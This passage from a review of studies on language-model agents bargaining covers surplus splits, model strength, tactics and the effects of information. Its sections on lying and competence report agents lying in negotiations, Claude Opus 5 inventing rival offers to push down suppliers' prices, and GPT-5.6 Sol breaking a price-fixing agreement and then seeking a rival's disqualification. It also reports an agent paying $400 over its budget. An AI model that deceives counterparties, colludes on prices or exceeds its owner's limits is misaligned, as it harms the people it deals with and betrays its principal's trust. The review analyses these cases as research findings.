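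When trades fail under full information, the negotiators know that a good deal exists but lose it while competing over how to split it. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyzed a different problem, in which private information makes some good deals fail. The losses were greatest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades under full information.

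The result also holds when the negotiators are different models rather than copies of one. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, and each pairing realized less of the gains under full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

### More agreements, less even splits

When the same models bargained in turns over a single good, full information often brought more agreements. A deal was always possible, and the two sides exchanged two, four or six messages, the last of which could only accept or reject. Erdogan and colleagues scored how even each deal was:

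evenness = 4 × buyer's share × seller's share.

An equal split scores 1 for evenness, and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average evenness of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If all the deals had been alike, the split would have gone from 70–30 to about 94–6. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, and its average evenness fell from 0.89 to 0.17, roughly a 96–4 split.

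The side that started also made the last offer, which let it issue an ultimatum. Grok 4.7 sellers with full information won 98.7% of the surplus when they started the six-message negotiation and 17.4% when they responded. When GPT-5.1's six-message negotiations reached the final offer, the proposer asked for a larger share than before in 76.5% of cases under full information and 40% under coarse information. These ultimatums rarely prevented a deal, because the other copy of the model usually accepted a small gain over nothing.

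By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 split the surplus almost equally when it had time to talk. Its evenness under full information rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Its heavy losses in the auctions were therefore due in good part to the sealed, single-shot format.

Claude Sonnet 5 instead tried to accept offers worse than no trade. It did this in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about the other side, and in 5.6% when it was told only that a worthwhile deal existed. It was given its own limit in both conditions. With full information, it never did this.

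A negotiation can also waste value without an impasse or a bad deal. In a game where two agents exchanged quantities of two resources, full information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, as the agents more often countered good offers with ones that gave themselves more but reduced the total. Full information raised Claude Sonnet 5's total gains from 72.1% to 85.6% because it helped the model find better exchanges.

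### Refusals that cost only a turn

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, the statistical agents that earned the most made offers that were often refused. They played in groups of three, and each player began with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. The game lasted nine turns, and on each turn one player proposed an exchange to the other two.

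Each agent kept a list of the values that the others might have, with a probability for each. It then chose the proposal with the highest value of

probability that someone accepts × own gain if they do.

This is the deal rate × share calculation applied to one offer at a time. A proposal that gains $3 if accepted, and is accepted half the time, is worth $1.50 on average, which is more than a certain gain of $1. An agent that chooses offers this way will make many that fail.

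However, negotiation in this game continues after a failed offer, and the refusal gives the agent information. If an agent offers two red chips for two green ones and both other agents refuse, it learns that neither values a red chip at more than $0.50 and can make a better offer on its next turn. In the two-colour game, these agents reached 74% of the highest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off.

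The language models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had few offers refused but often proposed exchanges that gained them little. In some, they gave away as many as five chips for one. GPT-4o earned about as much as the human players, and Gemini 1.5 Pro earned less.

Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so the result doesn't show that an aggressive agent would beat a mild one. The statistical agents' high earnings measure how much value the whole group created, and the agents' careful calculation may have contributed more to that value than their aggressiveness did. The agents also assumed that others would accept any trade that left them better off. That assumption would be wrong for people who refuse unfair offers, and in a one-off sale the agent would have no later turn to correct its mistake.

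## Do stronger models win, and by what means?

Researchers call a language model "stronger" because of its size, price, release date or scores on general tests, and these measures don't always rank models in the same order. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and slightly better at arithmetic, yet it won less of the surplus in PieArena. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained less on average than Claude 2.1 in their trading game, although GPT-4 was generally considered the stronger model at the time.

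In two market experiments, the AI company Anthropic compared its larger Opus models with its smaller Haiku models. Liang and Xu matched three companies' flagship models, which have no agreed order of strength. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) groups nine open models by their number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network): under 3 billion, 4 to 14 billion, and 15 to 70 billion. It compares the models' earnings with those of conventional programs that bargain on the same side of the market.

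A benchmark's rules can hide some of a stronger model's advantages. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a program keeps every model from breaking its own limits or taking back a concession, so a small model can't lose money through these mistakes, which a larger one might avoid. A model also forfeits the day's bargaining if it repeatedly fails to answer within 90 seconds. This could hurt larger models, which usually run more slowly on the same computer.

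### A market for real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the models traded goods that people actually owned. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee received $100 to spend and a Claude agent that advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them.

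The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

Across the two mixed runs, people completed about two more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku, a large difference given that the average person took part in between five and six deals per run. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each advantage was 12% or 13% of the average price of $20.05. The reported p-values imply wide 95% intervals for these price differences, roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50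 to $4.40 for buyers.

Two examples suggest how Opus got higher prices. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35, whereas Opus asked $60 for the same stone and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, but in another run Opus asked $75 for it, the buyer offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. The buyer's agent was playing a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request, but its pleading didn't get the price below the midpoint.

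In the ruby sale, Opus benefited from a higher anchor and from competition among buyers. The agents found their own trading partners, and Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from skill at searching, which two-player benchmarks can't measure, rather than from haggling.

The owners hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the goods and prices that Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily arise by chance. Making more deals also isn't always better for the owner, as when one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

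A 2025 study by Zhu, Sun, Pei and three colleagues (a different team from PieArena's) also found that weaker agents got worse prices. In its simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when both sides had equally capable agents, according to *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute. That is less than the 12% in Project Deal, but a percentage of the price doesn't show how much of the surplus changed hands. If the bargaining range for a $1,000 phone is $100 wide, an extra 2% costs the buyer $20, or a fifth of the surplus.

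In one of that study's negotiations, the buyer had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent talked the price down to $900 and bought it, going $400 over budget. This would be a success if judged by the discount, but the agent should have walked away.

### The model or the instructions

Some owners in Project Deal told their agents to be tough, and one asked for an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews to identify the aggressive owners. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their goods, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage was about $1, small enough to be chance. Aggressive sellers weren't clearly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

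Opening high may still help despite this result, because a high asking price is itself a hardball tactic and adjusting for it removes any anchoring effect. But asking prices also reflect quality, since someone with a better bicycle will ask for more. The owners chose their own styles and prices, so we can't tell from the data how much of the $6 came from anchoring and how much from the quality of the goods.

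Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) controlled the agents' instructions more closely. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. The researchers then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news article, reports the results for the 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other, cooperative half also had to make sure that everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. On a score based on the agents' own rankings of the books, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones. The difference between models was six times as large, with agents running on Opus scoring 0.12 points higher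 than those running on Haiku.

The score's accuracy depends on how well the agent knows what its owner likes. Agents ranked pairs of books the same way as their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent could therefore bargain hard for a book that its owner didn't much want. Anthropic concluded that the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

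Instructions may still matter in general. Project Deal's report notes some tension between its results and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, where every agent ran on the same small model, the winning prompt called for a thorough analysis before bargaining. The aggressive or ruthless instructions in Anthropic's markets mainly concerned the agents' manner rather than their method.

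PieArena also provides evidence that method affects results. With the extra steps of pro mode, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th to 7th of 13 models in the multi-issue cases, and Grok 3 rose from third to first. When models negotiated a job offer with copies of themselves, pro mode raised the joint surplus from 85% to 96% of the maximum for Grok 3 and from 80% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5, already at 96%, gained only one percentage point.

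Zhu and colleagues also tested the first of those steps, tracking the other side's position, on its own. This significantly increased the joint surplus for 3 of 12 models, and adding the planning step raised the number to 6. So for some models, understanding the opponent better may not be enough without a plan for using that knowledge. In the grocery experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, models likewise did poorly when they alone knew the other side's limit.

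The ablation doesn't show that planning is always the important step, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly with tracking alone but not with both steps, and no model received planning without tracking. The tests also measured how much surplus two copies of a model created together, so they don't show which step would help a model take more from a rival.

### A ranking that changes with the case

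On PieArena's overall leaderboard in base mode, skill estimates range from 0.222 for GPT-5 to −0.357 for ERNIE 4.5. In an otherwise even match between those two, GPT-5's expected share of the surplus would be 64%. Most gaps between models are much smaller. The next table compares models from the same company, with the newer or larger one first. The expected shares come from the skill estimates and assume an otherwise even match. The last two columns show how often each model correctly calculated the value of its own multi-issue deals.

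| Newer or larger model | Older or smaller model | First model's expected share | First model's arithmetic | Second model's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.6% | 83% | 80% |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 Mini | 54.4% | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 100% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | Grok 3 | 49.7% | 94% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 95% | 12% |
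| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 | 44.7% | 100% | 99.6% |

Each expected share has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. The larger model did better in the Claude and Grok 3 pairs, where the two models differ mainly in size. The newer model did no better in the Grok 4 and Gemini pairs despite being much better at arithmetic, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5. Size within a product line therefore seems to predict bargaining strength better than release date does, although only two pairs isolate the effect of size.

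These figures cover only completed deals, which favors some of the older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a deal in 84% of its matches and Gemini 3 Pro in 96%, so the newer model was more useful to its owner even if it won no larger a share of each deal.

No model was best at everything. These are the base-mode ranks of six models in the three cases:

| Model | Job offer | License | Contractor's price |
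|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 13 | 8 |

In an even match over the contractor's price, GPT-5's expected share of the surplus against Claude Opus 4.5 would be 69%. Over the job offer, Opus's expected share would be about 55%, although that lead is within the margin of error. Opus 4.5 out-haggled Haiku in Project Deal, so a model that beats a smaller one from the same company on price can still be a weak haggler compared with other companies' models.

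Combining the cases hides these differences, and the result depends on how the cases are weighted. Gemini 3 Pro had the third-highest average share but ranked seventh in overall skill, probably because the ranking model gives less weight to cases with unpredictable results. Gemini did best in the job offer, which was much less predictable than the price negotiation.

### GPT-5 against business students

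Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 bargain with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. In a sale of a small property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. The analysis covers 68 sessions, balanced by mode (base or pro) and by which side spoke first. GPT-5's lead was statistically significant in both modes, and the planning steps didn't clearly increase it.

But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the result could partly reflect an advantage of that role. In PieArena's contractor case, which is also a simple price negotiation, swapping roles changed GPT-5's expected share against Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points. If swapping roles had half that effect in the property case, in the buyer's favor, it would account for about five of GPT-5's ten points above an even split. The experiment shows that GPT-5 was a strong buyer in this sale, but it doesn't show how GPT-5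 would have done as the seller.

In the second exercise, a multi-issue job negotiation, the researchers assigned roles at random. GPT-5 took 46.2% of the surplus and the students 53.8%, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 40 sessions. GPT-5 had the planning steps, and the students had just been coached on this type of negotiation. Because the two exercises differ in the case, the coaching and the assignment of roles, it is impossible to tell which of these removed GPT-5's lead.

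### The same model against different opponents

A model's share also depends on its opponent. Liang and Xu matched GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 1,440 negotiations over supply contracts, with every model playing both roles against every other. All ended in agreement, so differences in the ability to close a deal did not affect the models' shares.

In negotiations over supply contracts, Gemini 3 Pro got 54.3% of the surplus as buyer and 57.0% as seller against GPT-5.2. PieArena's overall skill estimates for the two models are almost equal. The supply contracts lost value with every round, unlike PieArena's deals, so Gemini's lead may depend on delay reducing a deal's value.

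When GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9% and the seller 62.1%. Against Gemini, the more successful of the two models, GPT-5.2 did better as a buyer, with 43.0%, but worse as a seller, with 45.7%. The self-play figures come from the main experiment, and any differences in its conditions could explain part of the gap. Still, Liang and Xu conclude that a bargaining advantage depends on the pairing rather than on one model alone. A company that tested its purchasing agent only against a copy of that agent could badly misjudge how it would do against a supplier's agent.

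### Toughness

Stronger models may do better because they bargain harder. In Bergemann and colleagues' round-robin, the two most successful models conceded slowly or opened high, and Takenami and colleagues showed in an experiment that telling a seller to open high raises the price. The ruby sale in Project Deal also fits this pattern.

But telling a model to be tough didn't turn a weak bargainer into a strong one. In Project Swap, ruthlessness was worth a sixth as much as a better model, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, dominance barely affected earnings. A stronger model may be better at judging how long to hold out. A bicycle seller following an instruction to be tough would refuse either 50 or 59 from a buyer whose ceiling is 60. Refusing 50 gains the seller 5 if the buyer then pays 55, but refusing 59 loses 19 if the sale falls through and the seller has to take the shop's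 offer of 40.

PieArena can't settle the question as published, because its behavioral profiles don't include opening offers or concessions. Worse reputations are linked to larger shares, which may reflect hard bargaining, but the reputation score is too broad to show whether it does.

### Lying

Deception explains even less of the differences between models. In PieArena's multi-issue cases, the rank correlation between the 13 models' lie rates and their skill estimates is about 0.2. In the price-only case it is about −0.45, so the better hagglers tended to lie less. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.55 or below about −0.55 to make chance an unlikely explanation, so both of these could be due to chance.

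Zhu and colleagues found that, within a given model's matches, telling more lies than the opponent went with a slightly larger share. In the multi-issue cases, lie rates differ most between Gemini 3 Pro, at 0.48 lies per message, and Grok 3 Mini, at 0.03. If the association were entirely causal and also held between models, those extra lies would raise Gemini's share by about 1.5 percentage points in an otherwise even match. The skill gap between the best and worst models in the same cases is about 16 points.

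Claude Opus 5, which set the single-player record in the vending-machine simulations, invented cheaper rival offers to push down suppliers' prices, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It is unclear whether these lies contributed to the record, because no run compares Opus 5 with an honest version of itself, and good choices of stock and prices would also have raised its balance.

In the multiplayer version, breaking a promise gave only a brief advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin over wholesale, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Andon Labs cautions that the models knew they were in a simulation and that its observations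 aren't enough to compare their trustworthiness with confidence.

### Competence

Strong models might also do better because they make fewer mistakes. The evidence supports this explanation well for the total value of a deal and for avoiding losses, but much less for the share that one side takes.

Across PieArena's 13 models, the rank correlation between arithmetic accuracy and skill at claiming a share of multi-issue deals is almost exactly zero. In the regression on individual deals, a model that valued its deal correctly when its opponent didn't got 0.04 percentage points more of the surplus, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 1.6. The regression adjusts for each model's identity, so it would miss a benefit that a consistently accurate model gets in every match, but the near-zero correlation between models gives little sign of one.

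Following instructions precisely didn't matter much either. Claude Opus 4.5 led the multi-issue ranking although about 45% of its final answers in those cases broke the required format, often because it added commentary to otherwise correct terms. o4-mini-high never broke the format and got 96% of its arithmetic right, but came last.

Arithmetic is more closely related to how much surplus two copies of a model create, with a rank correlation of about 0.54, just short of statistical significance. In the job negotiation, two copies of GPT-5 reached 96% of the maximum surplus, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. If the maximum is 100, an even split gives each GPT-5 agent 48. A Flash agent would need 64% of its pair's 75 to get as much, which is the share GPT-5 would expect against the weakest model on the leaderboard. In contracts with several issues, finding good trades can therefore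 be worth as much to an agent's owner as winning a one-sided split.

More competent models are also better at keeping to their limits, which a ranking by surplus share can miss. In PieArena, models with poor arithmetic signed most of the deals that were worse than walking away. The agent that bought a $900 iPhone with a $500 budget made the same kind of mistake. Capable models now rarely make such mistakes, and they differ mostly in how they split the surplus from good deals.

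### Which studies recorded how the winner won

Many studies recorded who won but little about how they won. The table includes studies that compared different models, as well as Project Swap, which reran its market with different models.

| Study | Models compared | Outcome | Tactics recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Deal (Anthropic) | Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Prices and number of deals | Owners' instructions and asking prices |
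| Project Swap (Anthropic) | Opus and Haiku | Score based on book rankings | Assigned instructions |
| PieArena (Zhu and colleagues) | 13 models | Surplus share and deal rate | Lies and reputation, but not the pace of concessions |
| Supply contracts (Liang and Xu) | Three flagships | Surplus share | Number of rounds |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Five models | Surplus share and deal rate | Opening offers and concessions, but not lies |
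| Cattle Trade (Müller and Müller) | Seven models | Games won | Bluffs with cards, without messages |

A direct test would need data on offers and lies from the same matches. Zhu and colleagues have already published a suitable dataset from their experiments, which produced more than 25,000 transcripts. A researcher could extract each side's opening offer and concessions and add them to the regression to see whether the association with lying remains.

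### Newer models

PieArena's newest model is GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the supply-contract matches also used 2025 models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 have since competed in vending-machine markets, and Erdogan and colleagues have tested them in other trading games. None of the studies in the table ranks these three by surplus share or counts their lies. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* compares models by size tier, but its largest have 70 billion parameters and none is a frontier model.

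Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) reports that a new analysis of five leading models gave some of the clearest answers yet about which one comes out ahead, but it names neither the models nor the winner. The analysis is very probably the round-robin by Yale economist Bergemann and his colleagues, which also had five models and 15,000 negotiations. If so, the winner was o3, all five models date from 2025, and the article adds no independent evidence about newer ones.
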